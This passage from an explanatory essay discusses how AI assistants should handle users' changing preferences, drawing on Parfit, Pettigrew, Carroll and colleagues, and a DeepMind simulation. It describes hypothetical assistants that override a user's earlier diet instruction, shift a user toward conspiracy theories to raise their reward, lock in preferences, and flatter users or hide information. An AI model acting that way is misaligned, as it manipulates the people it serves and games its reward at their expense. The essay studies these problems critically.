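An assistant can also keep a written record of each user's preferences and let the user correct it. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, built a system that checks its notes before acting. If it finds nothing relevant and the request is ambiguous, it asks a question. If it then does the wrong thing, the user explains the mistake and the system rewrites the note. For example, it might change a user's favorite drink in the note from Coke to Sprite.

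In the test, simulated users first taught the system one set of preferences and then switched to another. The table shows how often the system did the right thing without further help after learning from users with the new preferences.

| Version | Household tasks | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No record | 44.8% | 27.0% |
| Record, with questions only | 35.7% | 56.0% |
| Record, with corrections only | 68.3% | 66.9% |
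| Record, with questions and corrections | 68.8% | 70.3% |

On household tasks, a record without corrections was worse than no record. Once the system had a note about someone's favorite drink, it no longer treated the request as ambiguous, so it stopped asking and kept serving the old drink. In theory, a system that receives clear corrections needs to make only about one mistake for each change of preference. Someone who changes favorite drinks three times in 1,000 requests would get the wrong drink about three times. Without corrections, mistakes can keep growing with the number of requests.

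It would be more useful if the assistant also asked questions when a note was old, or when the user mentioned an event that might have changed their preferences. This would suit the HorizonBench users, since both of the newer models did better when a sentence stated the new preference. The assistant also wouldn't have to assume that every new job changes how someone likes to receive advice. But too many questions would be annoying, and Liang and colleagues used simulated users who always explained what had gone wrong, while a real person might put up with the wrong drink or stop using the assistant without explaining why.

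## Whether the latest preferences are the ones that should count

When someone's favorite drink changes from Coke to Sprite, an assistant should bring Sprite. Discount factors, retraining and corrected notes all rely on the idea that newer preferences deserve more weight. The argument for this idea has three premises:

1. A system should serve people as they are now.
2. Their latest answers are the best evidence of what they want now.
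3. When their present preferences conflict with earlier ones, the present ones have more authority.

All of this seems right for drinks, but *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. Her latest preference is clear, but she made the earlier request to stop the assistant from following it.

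### Serving people as they are now

People always use a system after its developers have collected the data. Suppose the share of people who prefer A rises by one point a month. If the average comparison is three months old at release and people then use the system for a year, the data will understate that share by nine points on average. Even if every comparison came from the day of release, the average error would be six points. To reduce it further, developers would have to predict the trend or keep updating the system.

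When a choice has lasting effects, the person's later self has to live with them. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2018) gives the example of Fernando, whose pension scheme offers to donate 10 percent of his pension to charity once he retires. He would like to sign up, but he can't reverse the decision, and he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. An adviser that considered only his present preferences would commit him to donations he will object to for as long as they last.

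Serving the later person also raises a problem, because the choice can determine what that person is like. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri can become a conservation officer or a police officer. The conservation job suits her present values better. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her slightly better than the conservation job suits her now. An adviser that counted only her eventual satisfaction would recommend police work. By the same reasoning, it could recommend any job that changes people enough to make them like it.

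### When the latest answer is poor evidence

People often answer a repeated comparison differently without having changed their minds, so a few new answers are a noisy measure of what they now prefer. Some participants in the kidney study came to rely on fewer features. Keswani and colleagues suggest following that change if it came from learning, but not if it came from fatigue. People who kept wavering may not have formed a preference yet, so it would make sense to keep asking them.

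Some preferences reverse only because a reward has become close. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes people who care less about a reward the later it comes, with the steepest drop in the near future. Suppose you divide each reward by one plus the number of months until you get it. On March 1, a reward of 10 due on May 1 is worth 3.3, and a reward of 15 due on June 1 is worth 3.8, so you prefer to wait. On May 1, they are worth 10 and 7.5, so you take the smaller one. If an assistant always followed your latest choice, you would keep getting the smaller reward, although you preferred the larger one until a month before the smaller one was due.

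Pettigrew's account of temptation also bears on Alice's order. He discusses Bill, an atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed, Bill is terrified and wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks Bill's values probably haven't changed, even though this looks like a case where past values should overrule present ones. On this account, Bill still cares more about integrity than comfort, but fear keeps him from acting on his values as he usually would. That would explain why people feel torn when they are tempted, since they would have nothing to feel torn about if their values had simply switched.

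Pettigrew contrasts Bill with Brenda, an atheist who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*. She has a car accident on the way home and, like Bill, asks for a priest. Her values have really changed, so calling the priest fits them, but a record of her choices would be the same as Bill's. Similarly, Alice may be giving in to a craving, or she may have decided that her diet isn't worth the trouble. If it's a craving, refusing the fast food serves both her present and her earlier values.

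An assistant could wrongly dismiss any inconvenient choice as temptation, so it would need some evidence, such as Alice regretting similar orders the next morning. A later judgment can also be better because the person knows more, as when people lowered their trust ratings for a chatbot's answer after checking it. Gebreegziabher and colleagues, who collected those ratings, deliberately treat neither the immediate nor the delayed rating as the correct one.

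### Parfit on past desires

The best case for giving present preferences more authority comes from Parfit's discussion of people who change their minds. He argues that if you stopped wanting something because you no longer think it worth wanting, you can rationally ignore the old desire. More generally, he thinks that when your reasons depend on values or ideals, you must give priority to the ones you accept now. He compares this with belief. You can say that something is true even though you once didn't believe it, but you can't honestly say that it is true and that you don't believe it now.

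Parfit applies this to an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel. A young man values spontaneity and frequent risks, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he gave both sets of values equal weight, he would have to treat what he considers worthless as equal to what he considers worthwhile. Parfit argues that if the young man already believes the later values are better justified, perhaps because he expects to be wiser by then, he has in effect changed his mind. People's judgment can also get worse, as with the poets Parfit mentions who make worse and worse selections of their own poems. But someone who sees a change in their own values as a corruption still believes what they used to believe, even if they care less about it.

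The strongest reply is that it seems arrogant to assume you are more likely to be right today than at any other time. Parfit takes this seriously, but says you would then have to give equal weight not only to your own past and future values, but also to those of everyone else who is as likely to be right as you. That would be a strange way to run your own life. It may seem less strange to a developer, who already has to combine the answers of people who disagree.

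Another problem with using Parfit's argument to justify favoring recent data is that it concerns what a person should do given their own values, and a developer doesn't hold Alice's values, past or present. To the developer, both are things Alice has wanted. The developer needs a separate reason to follow her present values. The obvious one is that people should be able to run their own lives, but that includes making rules for themselves, so it can also be a reason to follow a rule Alice made earlier.

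People can lose a desire without changing their values. Some desires are conditional on still having them when the time comes. If you want to swim when the moon rises, you probably want to only if you still feel like it then. Most preferences about chatbots seem to be like this. Someone who wanted long answers last year presumably didn't want to keep getting them after their taste changed, so an assistant can drop the old preference without any loss.

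Other desires don't have this condition. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted to be one even if he later lost the desire. He then lost it without coming to think that poetry mattered less. He says most of us would find it hard to believe that he now has a reason to write poems. He also imagines spending fifty years working and paying to save Venice, then losing interest. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, and past desires count as much as present ones, he may have to keep paying for the rest of his life.

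Parfit points out a problem with ignoring past desires just because they are past, as these examples might lead us to do. If it matters that a desire is no longer present, it's harder to explain why desires we don't have yet should count as much as present ones. He raises this problem in arguing against the theory that we should always do what is best for our own lives as a whole. A developer who discards old preferences just because they are past would likewise have less reason to care that Fernando will object to the donations.

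### Pettigrew on past and future selves

Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to combine their values much as one might combine the values of different people. The value of an option is

value = (weight of self 1 · its value to self 1) + (weight of self 2 · its value to self 2) + …

Suppose the donations are worth 10 points to the present Fernando and −6 to the retired one. If each self gets half the weight, the weighted total is 2, so he should sign up. If the retired self gets two-thirds of the weight, the total is about −0.7, and he shouldn't. Calculating these totals requires putting both selves' values on the same scale, which is as much of a problem here as when combining different people's utilities. Pettigrew would give more weight to selves who are more closely connected to the present one, for instance because they share its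 memories or values.

Pettigrew also argues that the preferences of past selves sometimes deserve weight in a decision. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician in a band, but she lost that desire two weeks ago and now wants to study particle physics. She receives an offer for each on the same day. Her earlier selves gave up time with friends to practice and study, partly so that she could support herself while making music. Without their work, she wouldn't have a university place. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own interests to educate her and wanted her to go to university. Few people would criticize Roshni for letting that influence her decision.

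He concludes from cases like these that someone who has fairly benefited from certain sacrifices owes the person who made them some consideration, including when that person is an earlier self. Parfit's poet example doesn't mention any such sacrifice. If Parfit had given up a great deal to become a poet, it might seem less odd to give the old desire some weight.

The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind by arguing that you can't throw a book into someone's house and then demand payment. Pettigrew replies that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it. This is reasonable, but it limits what his principle can justify in an AI system. Even if Blandine owes something to her younger selves, it doesn't follow that her assistant may steer her toward the band. The assistant could remind her how much she once cared about music and leave the decision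 to her. The principle also doesn't specify how much weight to give a particular sacrifice, so a developer can't use it to choose a discount factor.

Alice's earlier request has a stronger claim than Blandine's ambition because it was an instruction about this situation. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard, replying to Parfit, argues that a person is unified by a principle that they see as their own and use to choose among their desires. On this view, Alice's rule about fast food may express who she is better than any particular craving.

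But rules can also go out of date. Alice might have recovered, or learned that her diet was bad for her, and a good assistant would be able to accept this. One compromise would be to let her decide, when she makes the rule, how she can cancel it. For example, cancellation might take effect after a day, which would usually give a craving time to pass without blocking a real change of mind.

### Experiences that change what people value

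The philosopher L. A. Paul studies transformative experiences, which teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise, change what they value, or both. Becoming a parent is the usual example. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses an objection by Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to a test for nudges. A nudge is a way of presenting options that influences a choice without removing any of them, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. Under the test, a nudge is acceptable if the person would approve of it afterwards, when fully informed and thinking clearly.

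Suppose the government nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. The new parent comes to love the child and approves of the nudge, but only because it changed the parent's values. If later approval were enough, a government could justify almost any nudge that made people like the result.

Pettigrew argues that asking both before and after fails too. In an example from his earlier book, Cheragh wants to write a novel that would meet her present literary standards. If she writes it, her standards will rise and she'll wish she hadn't bothered. If she doesn't, they will stay the same and she'll wish she had. Neither option satisfies her both before and after, but she has to choose one.

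Paul's work casts doubt on comparisons made both before and after a life-changing experience. People without children, for example, don't know what parenthood is like, and asking parents doesn't solve the problem because parenthood has changed their values. The strongest reply is that it would be absurd to ignore what people learn from parenthood, education or a new career just because the experience changed them. Pettigrew's weighted average counts both the earlier and the later values, so it doesn't discard what people learned, but someone still has to choose the weights.

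### When the system changes the preferences

An AI system itself can also change people's preferences. Continuing their example, Carroll and colleagues suppose that Alice's assistant was trained to maximize her future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health made her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her first request and supports her unhealthy habits. Alice ends up happy and approves of what it did, although her earlier self would have been horrified.

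To analyze such cases, they extend the standard model of an AI system that acts over many steps. In the standard model, each action leads to a new situation, and one fixed reward function scores every step. In the extended model, the person also has a cognitive state, which includes everything that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one state to another. If no course of action is best under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach, the model alone doesn't determine what the system should do.

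Their main example is about Bob. At each step, the system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the same thing at +100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The table gives the totals over ten steps, with doing nothing counted as 0.

| Who rates the steps | Always show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
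|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | +1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | 0 |

In the last row, Bob dislikes the first step and enjoys the other nine. A system that maximizes this total will turn him into a conspiracy theorist if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than 0. Recommender systems trained on clicks are in a similar position, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment and is up to date when the system receives it.

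Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this for cases with two possible cognitive states and a permanent, predictable change from one to the other. If the person's long-run average ratings would be higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change, because the higher ratings eventually outweigh any one-off loss.

No planning length is safe in every case. Planning less far ahead would protect Bob, but a system that optimizes only for the next step will show clickbait, because it gets the click now and the user's loss of trust comes too late to count. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

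### Eight objectives and their weaknesses

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a developer might give such a system. The last column shows what each recommends for Bob if he starts in his natural state.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main weakness | For Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards making people easier to satisfy | Influence |
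| Final reward | The person at the end, rating every step | Earlier objections don't count at all | Influence |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences or make the later person miserable | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up on helping people's preferences improve, and can still reward influence | Do nothing |
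| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with no influence on their preferences allowed | May allow little beyond doing nothing | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Less capable, and can still reward influence such as clickbait | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version of the person the developer considers correct | Someone has to choose, and the system may still change the person | Depends on the choice |
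| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often allows only doing nothing | Do nothing |

A system that uses only people's initial preferences still has a reason to influence them. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist at the start, the system will keep him that way. If he later returns to his natural state by chance, it will turn him back into a conspiracy theorist against his wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

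Relying on a person's initial preferences can also go wrong. In the paper's version of Parfit's poet example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. But once he is a poet, he will hate it, with a reward of −10 per step. A system that maximizes his initial preferences will make him a poet and keep him at it anyway.

Carroll and colleagues say that training language models on human feedback is closest to the final or myopic objective. Judges choose an answer after reading it, so they may choose one because it persuaded or flattered them, or because it hid information. Carroll and colleagues see this as one way to understand why chatbots tell people what they want to hear.

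ParetoUD, their own proposal, allows a system to act only if every version of the person would find the result at least as good as if the system had done nothing. Among the plans that pass, it chooses one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. If both the health-conscious Alice and the one who wants fast food would welcome a tasty, healthy meal, the assistant could suggest it. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues say a developer in that position should perhaps reconsider whether to build the system at all.

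### Why fresh comparisons don't settle the matter

Retraining on new comparisons does not solve lock-in if the system has already changed what people prefer. If it has turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, he will say in the next round that he likes conspiracy theories. His answers will be honest, recent and accurate, but retraining on them will not change how the system behaves.

This can also happen with a whole population. Suppose 55 percent of users prefer style A and 45 percent prefer style B, and a chatbot gives everyone the more popular style. After each round, a fifth of those who still prefer B get used to A and come to prefer it. The share who prefer A rises to 64 percent after one round, 71 after two and 85 after five. Each new survey seems to confirm that the chatbot was right to use A. But if the share had started at 45 percent, everyone would have got B, and after five rounds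 only 15 percent would prefer A. A small initial difference, perhaps due only to who answered the first survey, would have decided which style most people ended up preferring.

In this example, the data are fully up to date if the developer surveys everyone just before each update. Using a discount factor to give older answers less weight would make things worse in one respect, because the early answers are the only evidence that people were once almost evenly split.

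The developer could randomly choose some users as a control group and keep showing them both styles equally. If 55 percent of them still preferred A after five rounds, while 85 percent of the others did, the chatbot would be responsible for 30 points of the change. Carroll and colleagues define influence similarly, by comparing how someone's preferences develop with and without the system's actions. It can be hard to decide what "without" means, though, because people in the control group may talk to other users or use another chatbot. The comparison also wouldn't show whether the change was bad for people.

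### A simulation of changing norms

In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind study the opposite danger, that AI assistants could hold people to old values while the world changes. They simulated 1,000 people, each with their own assistant. Each person's values are a list of 60 numbers, 40 for society as a whole and 20 for the person's own community. A second list gives the values that would best suit current conditions. It drifts slowly, and in some tests it also jumps suddenly.

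At each of 10,000 steps, people's values move slightly toward the ones that suit current conditions, toward their neighbors' values and toward the assistant's picture of them. There is also a small random change. The assistant updates its picture of the person like this:

new picture = 0.9 · old picture + 0.1 · the person's current values

This is the same as learning from past values with a discount factor of 0.9 per step. Tomašev and colleagues use the term "alignment strength" for how strongly the assistant's picture pulls people back toward their earlier values, and they acknowledge that this use is unusual.

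A simplified version with one person and steady drift shows why this matters. Let v be the speed of the drift, λ the share of the gap that the assistant closes when it updates its picture (0.1 above), α the alignment strength, and w the rate at which the person adapts to new conditions. In the long run, everything moves at speed v. For the picture to move that fast, it has to be v/λ behind the person, so it pulls the person back by α · v/λ at each step. The person's own adaptation has to make up for this and also keep pace with the drift:

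w · (distance behind current conditions) = v + α · v/λ

Dividing the distance by v gives the delay in steps:

delay = (1 + α/λ) / w

With the usual settings of λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, people are 20 steps behind if the assistant doesn't influence them (α = 0), 40 steps behind if α is 0.1, and 120 if α is 0.5. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.5, the 120-step lag falls to 40. So in this model, giving more weight to recent values is clearly better.

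People in the model use the assistant less when its picture of them seems wrong. But the distance between a person's values and that picture is v/λ, however strong the pull is. People who are far behind therefore have no more reason to stop using the assistant than people who are nearly up to date. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In the model, flattery makes the trap worse by hiding the difference between the person's values and the assistant's picture.

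The simulations with sudden changes gave similar results. After a jump of 0.8 units, people with stronger pulls took longer to regain 90 percent of their earlier utility, which in this model measures how well their values and their assistants' actions suit current conditions. After an extreme jump of 1.5 units, a population with α at 0.1 recovered quickly, but one with α at 0.5 remained badly adapted for the rest of the run while still using its assistants heavily. In another set of tests, recovery was slowest when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1.

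In an extended version of the model, people's values also shape the conditions they live in, for instance through institutions, so holding people back also slows society. If institutions respond to people as quickly as people adapt to conditions, the paper's formula implies that society changes at half its potential speed when assistants have no pull, a third when α is 0.1, and a seventh when α is 0.5.

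These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The assistant always pulls toward the past, while the best values always lie ahead, so under steady drift a stronger pull can only do harm. The assistants also observe people's values without error. Real assistants would have to infer them from a limited number of noisy choices, and faster learning would then make their estimates less reliable. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updates could make a system swing back and forth.

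Tomašev and colleagues also propose that assistants should relax their pull and learn faster when a person's values are far from the ones that suit current conditions. This works well in the simulation, where the best values are known, but a real assistant would need a substitute for them. If it used prevailing opinion, it would help people adapt to harmful changes as readily as to good ones. Tomašev and colleagues mention the erosion of human rights as a change that people might be right to resist, and say their model can't distinguish such changes from good ones.

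### What makes a change legitimate

Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example can seem desirable if we change the story and keep the payoffs the same. Suppose that instead of conspiracy theories, the system gives Bob exercises after an injury. He hates the first session, but then comes to enjoy the exercises and wants to continue. Most people would welcome this change, so we can't judge from the payoffs whether a change is legitimate.

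We also can't solve the problem by banning all influence. According to Tomašev and colleagues, a 2024 experiment found that short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Tutors and therapists are useful partly because they change people, so a ban would rule out much of the good an AI tutor could do.

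There is more reason to count a person's new preferences if they wanted the change beforehand. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to value it a little less. He has a friend, Gail, who strikes a better balance, and he knows that spending time with her will make him more like her. If he asked an assistant to help him become less serious, changing his preferences would respect his wishes. Comparisons between serious and funny answers wouldn't reveal this wish, because Giang would still choose the serious ones. Someone would have to ask him which preferences he wants to have. Carroll and colleagues list a related limitation of their own model, which can't directly represent preferences about being influenced.

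Still, we can't require people to have wanted the change in advance. Brenda didn't go to Rome to find God, and people often come to value things they never expected to. In such cases, how the change happened seems more important, including whether the person had accurate information and time to think, and could have walked away. The test for nudges can take this into account if you ask people whether they are glad that someone nudged them, as well as whether they are glad about the choice. Bob may enjoy conspiracy theories but object when he learns that a system got him interested in them to keep him clicking. His objection would be a good reason not to count his new preference. If he doesn't object, the matter is less clear, since the system may also have changed how he feels about being influenced.

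Developers can apply some of these tests more easily than others. They can tell users what a system is trying to do, ask what kinds of influence they would accept, and compare them with a control group. They can also ask people to explain their changes of mind, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation is good enough. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either limit a system to actions that are clearly beneficial, which may leave it with little to do, or make difficult judgments about which influences are acceptable. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option, because people often manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of how to do it.
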